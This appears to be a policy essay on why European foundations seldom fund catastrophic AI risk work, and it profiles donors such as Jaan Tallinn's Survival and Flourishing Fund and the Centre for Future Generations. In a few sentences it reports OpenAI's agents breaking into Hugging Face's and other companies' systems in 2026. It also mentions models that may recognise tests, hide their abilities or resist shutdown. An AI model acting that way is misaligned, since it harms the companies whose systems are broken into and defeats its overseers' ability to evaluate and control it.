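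Many foundations also accept no unsolicited applications. The fund's grantees named 41 philanthropic funders that already supported them, but many grantees struggled to get introductions to funders that give by invitation only. The fund had begun to recommend grantees to partner foundations looking for new organisations to support. A catastrophic-risk group outside the fund's network does not get these introductions and may never learn that a foundation is looking. Operating foundations are even harder to approach. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Jahresbericht 2025* states that the founder's wishes determine what the foundation does.

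Open calls are only a partial remedy, because groups apply when they recognise their own work in the description. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that 74% of the applicants for its latest accountability grants were social justice organisations, and 26% worked mainly on technology. The fund wanted this result, since it seeks to bring social justice organisations into the debate. But a foundation that relied on the fund to find applicants would seldom hear from people who test frontier models.

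### The role of champions

In 2023 the fund concluded that a foundation enters a new field when someone inside it pushes for it to do so. That person may be a founder, a trustee, or a programme manager who sees how AI affects their own subject. The fund describes several cases without naming the foundations.

At one foundation, a culture programme manager who had previously worked for digital civil society groups proposed more work on digital art and on how technology affects art and society. The proposal fitted the culture programme and attracted the leadership's attention. The leaders then became interested in extending the foundation's work on AI and society wherever it clearly served the foundation's stated goals. Even so, the manager had to move slowly to stay within the limits the leadership had set for the programme.

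Another manager saw that AI could spread disinformation and extremism among young immigrants, and asked the foundation's leaders to extend its work to this danger. The proposal closely matched the fund's aims, but the leaders took a narrower view of the programme, and the manager did not expect to change their minds.

A trustee at a third foundation had become interested in AI and directed some money to two relevant conferences. The trustee had the authority that the youth manager lacked, but nobody on the staff knew the field, so the foundation was unlikely to go any further.

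Someone who wanted a foundation to fund work on catastrophic risk could copy the culture manager's approach. The head of a health programme might first propose a study of how hospitals could detect an engineered pathogen early. If that went well, the next grant could pay for tests of whether AI models help people make such a pathogen. The board would see both as health grants, and the foundation would not need a position on superintelligence.

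These cases are weaker evidence about causes than they seem. Almost every new programme has someone who argued for it, so a researcher who looks for a champion after a foundation has changed will nearly always find one. To show that champions cause the change, the fund would have had to compare similar foundations with and without them. The two unsuccessful cases are more informative because they show that a champion also needs a leadership willing to interpret the programme broadly and staff who can do the work.

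Change can also come from the top, as at Fondation de France, an umbrella body for more than 900 foundations. It was planning to make digital transformation one of three main challenges in a five-year strategy, and had identified around 23 member organisations that already worked on the subject or could. The fund thought this approach might achieve more, and faster, than the gradual change it saw elsewhere. But Fondation de France, too, was short of qualified staff, which slowed its planning.

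### What should follow if habit is the cause

If habit explains the gap, AI should enter foundations through their existing programmes, and major changes should come when foundations renew their strategies, regardless of how the technology develops in between. Events since 2023 mostly support the first prediction, but the evidence on the second is more mixed.

The Robert Bosch Stiftung made AI its main theme for 2026, after giving special attention to democracy in 2025. Its chief executive, Bernhard Straub, publicly backed the theme by writing the article that introduced it. In the article, the foundation asks whether it is ready to change and what it would be willing to lose for something new, but its examples of AI funding come mostly from existing programmes. Bosch's choice shows that a large foundation can move AI to the top of its agenda from one year to the next, without waiting for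 a five-year plan to end, although another theme can replace it just as quickly.

At the Bertelsmann Stiftung, too, AI is one module of a broader project on digitalisation, alongside another on data.

Stiftung Mercator's *Start of the new five year strategy period* explains that the foundation has kept its four broad subjects for the five years from 2026. This fits the first prediction, but the timing counts against the idea that strategy cycles kept catastrophic risk out. Mercator could have added the subject at this renewal, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, but none of its new aims, including those for digital policy, mention it. Mercator presumably settled most of the strategy in 2025, before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, so its staff may have had less reason to consider the subject than they would today.

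Stiftung Mercator's next full strategy would normally begin in 2031, and until then earlier commitments will limit what the foundation can do. Its *Committed to a resilient democracy and society* notes that it typically supports organisations for several years. The European AI & Society Fund's strategy also lasts until 2030. An applicant who missed the latest round of planning may therefore have to wait more than four years for the next one at both funders.

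A strategy can still change before it ends. Lars Grotewold, who became Mercator's chairman in January 2026, has said the foundation will keep adapting its work as circumstances require during the five years. He led Mercator's climate work from 2009 and co-founded several think tanks during that time, so he knows how to build up a subject from inside a foundation. A programme manager who wanted to fund frontier AI testing could quote his promise in the proposal.

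A foundation without fixed strategy cycles is a better test of how much those cycles matter. Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, the Swiss sister foundation, began a five-year strategy in 2021 but has since abandoned such cycles, according to Philea's *Futures Philanthropy*, which draws on a survey and interviews from 2022 and 2023. The staff look for early signs of social change, collect them in a monthly bulletin and try out new ideas in a "Futures Lab". They regularly discuss the results with the board and adjust their plans.

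If strategy cycles were the main obstacle, this foundation should have been among the first to take up catastrophic AI risk. Philea's examples are urban surveillance, public interest journalism and finance's role in social change, all close to the foundation's existing concerns, which include democracy and the climate. More flexible planning seems to have helped the staff find new subjects near the old ones, but it did not lead them to frontier AI. This is only one foundation, though, and Philea described it before most of the recent evidence about dangerous capabilities appeared.

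The growth of the European AI & Society Fund shows how slowly foundations can move even on a subject they like. In 2021 the European foundations that the fund interviewed widely agreed that work on AI and society was essential and that time was running out. One interviewee had never seen such a large imbalance between industry and civil society, and feared that governments would soon rely entirely on companies for advice. Two years later, interviewees said that excitement about ChatGPT made it easier to win colleagues over. The fund tried to attract foundations with learning lunches and, later, quarterly briefings. It had 14 partners in June 2023, 17 at the end of 2024 and 18 when it announced its latest pledges.

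That is a net gain of four partners in about three years, some of them from outside Europe. This slow growth is probably the best evidence that habit matters, because these foundations had no obvious objection to the work. If they are slow to fund something they consider essential, they will probably take at least as long to fund work on catastrophic risk, which is less familiar. Partner numbers are an imperfect measure, because some foundations refuse to join any pooled fund and may have increased their own AI grants instead.

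### What people in the sector say about boards

People who work in or with foundations seem to recognize that AI is important, but often doubt that boards will keep up. In a 2023 Philea survey, they ranked AI and automation second among the long-term trends that would shape philanthropy, behind climate change. Of the listed dangers that could harm philanthropy from within over the next decade, they most often rated conservative boards as a high risk (42%), followed by slow adaptation (37%) and a focus on mainstream topics (32%).

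The survey had 238 respondents, and only about half came from philanthropic organisations. The rest included campaigners and researchers, some of whom may have blamed boards for refusing them money. The results show what respondents thought of boards, which may differ from how boards made decisions.

Other parts of Philea's publication fit less well with the idea that catastrophic risk never came up. Philea describes the uncertainty about AI as whether it will be a tool for the common good or a tool to preserve "profit, power and control", which leaves out systems nobody controls. It also gives the "threat of malevolent AI" as an example of a dominant image of the future that can crowd out alternatives. Its staff had clearly heard of catastrophic AI risk, at least in its science-fiction form, and distrusted the influence of such stories. That distrust is closer to a conviction than a habit,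 although Philea does not decide what its members fund.

Newer research does not settle the matter. Stähle (2026), in *Foundation Governance Today and Tomorrow*, gives early results from a 2025 survey by Philea, the author's employer. More than 95% of respondents rated trust and alignment between a foundation's board and its management as very or extremely important for good governance. Such alignment could help a foundation act quickly once its leaders agree, but it could also discourage a programme manager from raising a subject that the board might find strange. In the United States, the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *AI With Purpose* examined how foundations and non-profits use and think about AI, which again is a different question from what AI work they would fund.

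Nobody appears to have published a survey on whether the boards of European foundations have ever discussed catastrophic AI risk. A researcher could ask 50 foundations, at little cost, whether the subject had come up, whether they had received a proposal and, if they had declined one, why. Until someone does, nobody can say with confidence how many boards rejected the subject and how many never considered it.

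### Foundations can move quickly

The main objection to the habit explanation is that the same institutions acted fast when Covid struck and when Russia invaded Ukraine. If strategy cycles and cautious boards did not stop them then, habit cannot fully explain the gap.

The European AI Fund's history supports the objection. In roughly its first year, the fund set up a special grant for groups monitoring how governments used data and automated decisions to fight the pandemic. It saved time by inviting selected organisations to apply. The personal networks that shut out unknown applicants in normal years can therefore speed up a foundation's response in a crisis.

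American funders showed similar flexibility. They commit their budgets years in advance, but after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, several gave founding grants to groups that fight racial bias in AI, such as Data for Black Lives. By 2023, European foundations were spending so much in response to the war in Ukraine that they had less money for new subjects. That response has lasted, and in 2025 the Robert Bosch Stiftung was still paying for plans to rebuild Ukrainian cities such as Voznesensk.

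Foundations can also act together. According to the Robert Bosch Stiftung, 16 German foundations took a joint public position in April 2026 on digital sovereignty and freedom of expression. Philea's *98% of responding foundations report progress as Philanthropy For Climate movement expands* (2026) shows that 962 foundations in 30 countries, many of which focus mainly on other subjects, have signed a shared climate commitment. But signing a statement costs a foundation much less than hiring staff and making grants in a new field.

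A partial reply to the objection is that in each emergency, foundations did work they already understood. The Covid grant paid for scrutiny of public technology, which was the fund's usual work, and Bosch's project in Ukraine combines urban planning, entrepreneurship and social inclusion. Both crises also had visible victims, so foundations could see the harm without a technical adviser. Quick reactions can also fade. By 2023, a programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation, a large US funder, reported that American interest in funding work against AI bias was already receding.

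This reply explains what the foundations funded in a crisis better than it explains why they acted at all. They acted because their leaders thought the situation was urgent. Leaders who do not fund catastrophic-risk work may never have looked at the evidence, which would be a matter of habit. Or they may have looked and found the work less urgent than other causes, which would be a judgement about priorities even if nobody wrote it down.

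Habit probably explains more at some foundations than at others. It is a convincing explanation for a small foundation where one programme manager covers all of technology, applicants need an invitation and the board meets to approve a list. It is less convincing for Stiftung Mercator, whose staff already follow the debate about frontier AI and which has just renewed its strategy. The grant lists for 2026 will provide some new evidence. If established foundations made emergency grants for frontier AI testing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, what they had lacked was a sense of urgency. Habit is the likelier cause if even the foundations that were alarmed by the incident made no such grants.

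## The questions on which these positions part

Grant lists show what foundations did in 2026, but whether those choices were right depends partly on values and partly on facts that someone could check: whether catastrophic-risk work takes attention and money from AI-and-society work, whether a foundation can choose good grants without technical staff, whether European money would earn more trust than American money, and whether foundations that change slowly can build a new field in time.

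### Attention and money

Critics who call talk of existential risk a distraction are right only if the two kinds of work compete. The case for funding work on catastrophic risk is stronger if they do not, though it could survive some competition if the risk is large enough. If habit explains the funding gap, competition should arise mainly inside foundations, where programme managers have to divide a fixed technology budget.

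The best evidence on attention comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, which two political scientists at the University of Zurich reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

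Participants in the first experiment judged what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second judged how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be. Those in the third answered all of these questions. The table shows the change in ratings of present harms among people who had read the existential-risk headlines.

| Experiment (2024) | Participants | Capability | Likelihood | Impact |
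|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 (5-point scale) | | |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | | +0.36 (10-point scale) | −0.42 (10-point scale) |
| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 (5-point); +0.14 (10-point) | +0.07 (10-point) | +0.11 (10-point) |

If warnings of catastrophe crowded out concern about present harms, these figures would be consistently negative, but only one is. The fall in May was about 5% of the scale, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance). Only the increase in February clearly met that threshold. The June experiment is the more reliable guide to impact, because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But it included nobody from Britain, so the only Europeans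 in the research took part in the May experiment, which found some evidence of distraction.

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on the five-point scale. But participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

Five headlines in one sitting are a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and the participants were members of an online survey panel, not programme managers or officials. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as false. It fairly points out in the study's favour that Hoes has called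 the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom" and so had no obvious wish to defend them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, takes a position between these two. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. There are examples on both sides. Three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, but President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most capable models.

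There is less evidence on money, but it does not suggest a large shift. In August 2023, a few months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that fights bias in AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. The European AI & Society Fund has gained four partners since June 2023, when catastrophic risk was often in the news. American interest in funding work against bias did fade, but the Fund heard that there had been little movement since the push of 2020, so most of the slowdown came before the warnings of 2023.

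None of this shows what happens when one foundation takes on both kinds of work. Suppose a foundation spends €2 million a year on technology and moves a tenth of it to catastrophic risk. Its other technology grantees lose €200,000, roughly two typical grants from the European AI & Society Fund. If the board instead takes the money from a health programme or from a rise in investment income, those grantees lose nothing. The board therefore partly decides whether the two kinds of work compete.

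Climate philanthropy also has to divide money between present damage and future danger. Stiftung Mercator has widened its climate programme from 2026 to include adaptation to warming, alongside its older work on cutting emissions. The announcement includes no budgets, so the new work may still take money from the old.

American data would allow a direct test. The McGovern and Packard foundations have both given money to the AI Safety Fund. Researchers could compare their AI-and-society grants before and after those gifts with the grants of similar foundations that gave nothing to the fund. If AI-and-society grants fell at McGovern and Packard but not at the others, the critics would have much stronger evidence than any survey of newspaper readers can provide.

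### Choosing grants without technical staff

Programme managers who find AI "too technical" have a sound reason to stay out if only a specialist can tell a good proposal from a bad one. But if outside help is enough, a foundation could overcome its lack of technical staff within months, and its failure to do so looks more like habit.

Campos and Schiff explain why the task is hard even for specialists. AI safety researchers disagree about which problems matter most, and a technical advance can make a line of research obsolete halfway through a grant. Grant-makers need to understand machine learning, politics and international relations. Even specialist funders hire advisers for narrow subjects.

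Some foundations may already employ the person they need. At one foundation interviewed in 2023, a programme manager trained in computer science was working on technology's effects on society and pressing colleagues to take a broader view of them. The head of a programme also doesn't have to be an expert in its subject. Lars Grotewold, who built up Mercator's climate work, trained as a molecular biologist and had worked in the secretariat of the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises governments on research. He knew how science works, and Mercator sent research proposals to outside experts for peer review. It could rely on them because climate science had many researchers who did not depend on the foundation for money, whereas far fewer such researchers work on tests for loss of control.

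The share of a foundation's budget that expertise takes up depends heavily on how much the foundation wants to give. Suppose a specialist costs €90,000 a year and an adviser €1,000 a day. If a foundation plans to spend €300,000 a year on catastrophic-risk work, employing a specialist would take 30% of the money, and 20 days of advice would take about 7%. At €3 million a year, the specialist's share falls to 3%. At the pooled fund Civitates, six staff at €90,000 each would take about 9% of the budget.

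Hired advisers are therefore a cheap way to start, but they usually only judge the proposals that reach them, while a pooled fund's staff also look for better ones. Foundations interviewed in 2023 also valued a pooled fund's access to countries and projects they could not reach themselves. But the staff's expertise has to be in the right subject. The European AI & Society Fund's staff know digital rights and social justice, so joining the fund would not help a foundation judge a test of whether a model can hide its abilities.

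Regranting means giving money to an organisation that chooses the final recipients, as Founders Pledge does with its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. The original donor needs the least knowledge but gives up the most control. Founders Pledge made its grants for the EU's AI Office only in 2026, so it is too early to judge them. The European Climate Foundation (ECF), which pooled the money of eight foundations by 2012, has a longer record, but in climate work.

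Lorentz and Meier (2012) collected some of its results in *Strategische Philanthropie zum Klimaschutz*. In late 2010 the ECF helped ten companies set up a German association for energy efficiency, which within a year and a half had almost 60 members and could fund itself. From 2008 the ECF also supported a campaign office against new coal power stations, and the campaigners credited themselves and their allies with stopping 17. Lorentz ran Mercator and Meier ran the ECF, and both foundations paid for the publication, so the donors were reporting their own successes. Some of the power stations might have failed for financial reasons anyway.

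The most useful example in the collection concerns car emissions. The European Commission was working on limits for carbon dioxide from new cars, but it had little money for research and relied mostly on data from manufacturers, who had an interest in making the limits look expensive. American regulators had more than 50 technical staff and over $15 million for research. With support from Mercator and the American ClimateWorks Foundation, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, worked with the ECF to adapt the American studies to European cars, and hired the same engineering firms. Their preliminary estimate of the cost to manufacturers was about two thirds below earlier figures based on industry data.

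Mercator needed to see that a regulator lacked independent figures and to find an organisation that could supply them, but its own staff did not have to simulate engines. A European foundation could do something similar for the EU's AI Office, which also has to check the work of companies that know more than it does. The quality of that work would be harder to establish, however, because researchers still disagree about how to test a model that may recognise the test. The engineers who ran the engine simulations used the same methods as carmakers, which made their results hard to dismiss.

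A foundation could run a small trial to test whether its own programme managers, helped by an outside adviser, would choose much the same projects as a specialist funder. Both groups would assess the same 20 old proposals, with the results removed. If their choices were similar, the foundation would have less reason to hire a specialist. Agreement would not prove that either group was right, so someone would also have to check what each project had achieved, which may take years for technical research.

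### Trust and the source of money

Coefficient Giving and the European AI & Society Fund disagree about much else, but both believe that officials and campaigners care who pays for policy work. If they are right, European funding would make a catastrophic-risk group more credible in Brussels or Berlin and weaken the objection that a few wealthy American donors decide which AI dangers Europe discusses.

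The objection has less to do with nationality than it seems. When the European AI & Society Fund criticised technology philanthropists in 2023, it made exceptions for the Omidyar Network and Luminate, which eBay's founder funds, because they worked with established European foundations. The fund's own donors include several other American foundations. Jaan Tallinn's money is European, but it would meet most of the same criticism because it comes from a technology fortune whose owner decides how to spend it.

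A grant from an old foundation with an independent board would expose the recipient to less suspicion, because the people making it would have no stake in an AI company and would have to account to colleagues for their choices. Some suspicion would remain. The engineering group behind the Robert Bosch Stiftung, for example, has its own interests in how the EU regulates technology. And if a European foundation passed its money to an American regranter, critics could reasonably ask who had really made the decision.

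Agora Energiewende, a Berlin think tank on the shift to renewable energy, shows how difficult it is to separate the effect of local money from other causes. Mercator and the ECF founded it in 2012. By December 2013, according to Agora Energiewende (2013), the incoming economics minister had chosen its director, Rainer Baake, as permanent state secretary. This was one of the most senior posts in the ministry and made him one of the people in charge of German energy policy.

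But Baake had already become a state secretary in the environment ministry in 1998, so he brought his contacts to Agora. The money was not purely European either, because the ECF belonged to an international network around ClimateWorks. The backing of a well-known German foundation as a founder may have helped Agora, or officials may have trusted Baake and paid no attention to the donors.

Agora's working methods also invited trust. It brought politicians, company managers and associations together under the Chatham House rule, which barred them from quoting one another, and planned to publish the studies they discussed. Baake said that it would set out several possible routes to renewable energy and the consequences of each, and leave the choice to politicians. A group working on frontier AI could adopt the same methods, whoever funded it. American funding has not prevented interface from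 becoming a leading German think tank on technology policy.

European money would most clearly reduce a group's dependence on its largest donor. A policy group that receives 80% of its income from Coefficient Giving has to consider how that donor will react to a report. If a European foundation pays a third of the budget, the group can lose either donor and survive. This benefit does not depend on what officials think of the donor, so it is a safer reason for a European grant than the hope of better access to those officials.

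A group with both European and American donors could test whether European funding improves access to officials. It could send the same policy paper to several hundred officials, truthfully naming a European donor on half the copies and an American one on the rest, and compare the number of replies. Researchers could also use the European Commission's published records of meetings with lobbyists to see whether groups get more meetings after their first European grant. They would need to account for the fact that foundations may choose groups whose influence is already growing.

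### Climate as a precedent

Climate change was once a distant, technical risk that most foundations ignored, so it is the obvious test of whether slow institutions can build a field around such a risk. Grotewold, now Mercator's chief executive, has first-hand experience of building such a field, having co-founded the think tank Agora Energiewende, its sister think tank on transport, a climate research institute and the news service Clean Energy Wire.

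German foundations were late to fund environmental and climate work. The journalist Ulrich Brömmling recalls, in the collection edited by Lorentz and Meier, that almost no foundation outside conservation and forestry took an interest in the 1980s, when dying forests were a major political issue in Germany. The large environmental foundations started work around 1990, and in the mid-1990s environmental foundations were only 3% of all German foundations. In 2009 Lorentz caused outrage by saying that German foundations had slept through climate change completely. Brömmling thinks the word "completely" was unfair to the environmental foundations, which had issued a joint declaration on climate change in 2007. But in 2012 Mercator was still the only large German foundation outside the environmental sector with its own climate programme.

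Mercator had started that programme in 2009, 21 years after governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science. From 2009 to 2011 it put more than €30 million into climate projects, including €17 million over eight years for the research institute. It set up a European platform for renewable energy with the ECF in 2010 and Agora in 2012. Most of its delay came before it decided to fund climate work, and much less came from building organisations.

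Agora was not especially expensive. Its two founders gave it €15 million for 2012 to 2017, and in 2016 they promised the same again until the end of 2021. Agora Energiewende (2016) put its funding at roughly €3 million a year, for a staff of 20. That is close to what the European AI & Society Fund awarded in new grants in 2024, but it all went to one organisation. Stiftung Mercator (2016) explained that evaluations had been positive and that Agora had become an important and recognised voice on the energy transition. The evaluations measured Agora's standing, which is easier to establish than its effect on emissions. The German government had decided in 2011, before Agora opened, to leave nuclear power, so the think tank helped work out a policy whose general direction was already fixed.

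The two founders gave up control of Agora in May 2021, when they transferred their shares to its managers, according to Agora Energiewende (2021). By then the transport think tank had become a separate organisation, and others for industry and agriculture followed. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Plotting the Path to Carbon Neutrality* gives Agora's later budget as €19 million, about 80% of it from private foundations around the world.

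This is only partly encouraging for people who want European foundations to fund catastrophic-risk work. A foundation that decided in early 2027 and kept to Mercator's pace would open its think tank in 2030, and three years is a long time in AI. It could save time by supporting existing groups, and the example of the energy efficiency association suggests that a small organisation can become useful within two years. But a foundation that took 21 years to reach the decision would be too late to help.

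The comparison also makes AI risk look easier to fund than it is, because climate funders had advantages that catastrophic-risk funders lack. By 2009 the IPCC had published four major assessments, so a board could accept that the danger was real without judging the science for itself. The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent, but its experts disagree on how likely a catastrophe is. Climate funders also had measurable targets, such as Mercator's aim of helping to cut Germany's greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from 1990 to 2020.

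Climate damage was also visible. Grotewold wrote in 2012 of heatwaves, storms and floods in central Europe and of failed harvests in poorer countries. OpenAI's July 2026 break-in was a visible AI incident, but the harm was to companies and their computer systems.

Most importantly, foundations joined a climate movement that others had built. In the collection's closing theses, Grotewold and Martin Rocholl of the ECF wrote that scientists had alerted politicians to the problem and campaign groups had created the public pressure. They argued that the time for setting the agenda was over and that foundations should now help to find solutions. If that is how foundations usually enter a field, they will take up catastrophic AI risk only after others have persuaded politicians and the public that it matters. The ECF is a partial exception because its coal campaign also applied pressure, but it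 was a specialist climate body.

AI has no movement comparable to the climate movement. Campos and Schiff, writing before the incidents of 2026, found that the largest movement for AI safety was still very small and consisted overwhelmingly of experts. They blame this partly on the field's early decision to present AI risk as a technical problem for researchers, which left ordinary people with little to do. Climate campaigners, by contrast, could ask supporters to march, vote or change what they bought.

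The way advocates describe the risk may be part of the problem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and cite a test of messages on 1,063 people as support. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and the test measured reactions to messages, which are easier to produce than a movement. But the result is consistent with that of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants also worried more about present harms.

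Grotewold and Rocholl gave similar advice about climate. They warned that a policy justified mainly by fear soon reaches its limits, and preferred to stress cleaner air, better health and lower spending on imported fuel. Some catastrophic-risk work has similar benefits. Better detection of new pathogens also helps in a natural epidemic, and models that follow instructions reliably are more useful to a hospital. A foundation could pay for both without waiting for a movement. Research on how a future system might resist shutdown would be harder to justify this way.

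German foundations were slow to take up climate change even though scientists had described the danger for decades. This supports the habit explanation, because it shows that their silence on AI need not mean they have judged it unimportant. But Mercator changed course within a few years under leaders who wanted to, which weakens that explanation by suggesting that committed leaders can overcome habit. Researchers would need other cases, such as early grants on nuclear war or pandemics, to find out whether foundations can also act before scientists agree and campaigners mobilise.

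Grotewold was building up Mercator's climate division three years before Agora opened, so a Mercator job advertisement for a head of frontier AI may be an earlier sign of change than a grant.

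## European founders and wealthy families who fund catastrophic-risk work

European money for catastrophic-risk work comes mostly from technology founders and family offices, which can start giving without waiting for a new strategy or a new head of department. The best-documented donor is the Skype programmer Jaan Tallinn. Others publish much less about their grants, and some rich founders interested in AI invest in start-ups or laboratories instead.

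### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

According to Longterm Wiki, Tallinn became interested in the subject in 2009 through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who was among the first to argue that a very capable AI could destroy humanity. Tallinn later founded and funded institutes that study such dangers. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports that TIME magazine singled out two of them, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

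In 2020 Jaan Tallinn made a five-year pledge that tied his giving to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2024 the pledge required at least $42 million, which was 20,000 times the lowest price of ether that year. If that price had been half as high, he could have kept his pledge with $21 million, so grantees could not rely on the higher sum. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. The pledge has ended, though he has said he will keep giving.

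Much of the money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Tallinn to make. In its 2025 round, 12 outside evaluators estimated how much good each applicant would do with the first slice of money, the next slice and so on, and entered their estimates into the fund's software. Tallinn entered how much he wanted to rely on each evaluator, and the software calculated how the money would be divided if he delegated more or less of it to each of them.

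Suppose an evaluator gives group A 10 points for its first $100,000 and 4 points for its second, because the group could hire one good researcher but probably not two. Group B gets 6 points for its first $100,000. If the evaluator has $200,000 to allocate, each group receives $100,000. Evaluators whom Tallinn trusts more have more to allocate. The evaluators can change their scores as they discuss the applications, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

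This method lets a few enthusiasts fund a project that most of their colleagues would pass over. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant by the panel that recommended it. ACS Research, an AI safety group in Prague, received $706,000. The six general evaluators recommended only $17,000, and a three-person panel specialising in AI and freedom recommended the other $689,000. A foundation board that needs broad agreement might well have turned the group down. However, one panel's mistake can also cost a lot of money.

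A round takes six to eight months, but approved applicants can receive a smaller "speculation grant" within about a month. Over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had already received one. Tallinn or the fund's advisers choose the people who approve these early grants, and those people therefore do much of the selection.

Adding up the rounds in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 announcement gives these yearly totals:

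| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2019 (one round) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |

The 2023 total includes $9.6 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The 2025 total includes about $9.7 million in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipients also raise money from others. Without these pledges, the 2025 total is $25.2 million, hardly more than in 2024. Tallinn introduced the pledges to push applicants to seek other donors, because competition for the fund's money had become "ridiculously" intense. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

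The fund's 2024 total is less than half of the $51 million that Tallinn reported for that year. Some of the difference may be money from the 2023 rounds that he paid out late. He must have given the rest outside the published rounds, so the grant lists show only part of his giving.

Charities in continental Europe were due to receive only about $2.0 million of the $34.3 million recommended in the fund's 2025 round, or 6%. After ACS Research, the largest sums were $400,000 for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, $311,000 for SaferAI in France and $251,000 for OAISIS, a whistleblowing project with a German host charity. Three projects with Czech charities and a Dutch legal group shared the remaining $344,000. Counting The Future Society, which also works on EU policy but is legally based in the United States, would raise the share to about 7%. By comparison, two British policy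 centres and two Oxford groups received $2.35 million between them.

The announcement lists only successful applicants, so it is unclear whether continental groups seldom apply or are less likely to succeed. The rules are not a major obstacle for charities, since the fund accepts them from any country that the United States does not consider an adversary. Continental companies face more difficulty, because the fund generally supports companies only in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, and may set stricter conditions elsewhere to comply with American charity law. Tallinn's money is European, but it looks much less so to an official in Brussels because he gives it through an American fund.

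He funds a wider range of subjects than critics of technology philanthropy might expect. The freedom panel looks for ways to prevent governments or companies from using AI to concentrate authority, a goal close to the European AI & Society Fund's concern about corporate power. A third panel, on fairness, considers how AI could help people with little power, and in 2025 it recommended $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University. But the fairness panel allocated only $1.8 million, slightly less than planned, while the freedom panel allocated $14 million, three and a half times its planned maximum. In 2026 the fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, each worth $2 million to $4 million.

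### Steven Schuurman and the Centre for Future Generations

The Dutch entrepreneur Steven Schuurman founded the software companies SpringSource, which VMware bought in 2009, and Elastic, which is listed in New York. In 2021 he and Laurens de Groot launched the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023. CFG's *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023) shows that Schuurman's giving vehicle, the Dreamery Foundation, promised €2 million a year for the first five years. According to CFG's *Funding principles*, the Tanka Foundation also provided seed money, and the two foundations together cover CFG's baseline costs for that period.

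Schuurman's stated reason, in Centre for Future Generations' *Steven Schuurman*, is that technology often moves too fast for the public sector to keep up. The 2023 plan warned of a catastrophic or even existential threat to democracy and to humanity as a whole if lawmakers failed to deal with new technologies. Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), which replaced it, uses neither "catastrophic" nor "existential", although it still describes some frontier AI research as potentially dangerous. By then CFG had begun to look for a wider range of donors, who may prefer a more moderate tone, but the plan gives no reason for the change.

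AI is only one of Schuurman's causes. In 2021 he gave $1.5 million to the youth climate groups Fridays for Future and Earth Uprising, according to Axios' *Youth climate activists get boost from Dutch tech billionaire* (2021). The Dreamery Foundation has also backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at the European level. These interests resemble those of the democracy and climate funders who support AI-and-society work, so he is an exception in also funding work on catastrophic risk.

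CFG's main proposal on AI is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. This international institute would carry out potentially dangerous frontier research under democratic oversight. In its annual report for 2025, CFG says its second study of the idea, published in January 2025, helped move it to the top of the EU's agenda. CFG's influence is hard to establish, because the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already floated the idea in 2024.

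The effect on catastrophic risk is also uncertain. A public laboratory could study dangerous systems without commercial pressure to release them. But it would also be one more organisation building frontier AI, and private companies might respond by moving faster. A donor who supports CFG for safety reasons should ask what would stop the institute from intensifying this competition.

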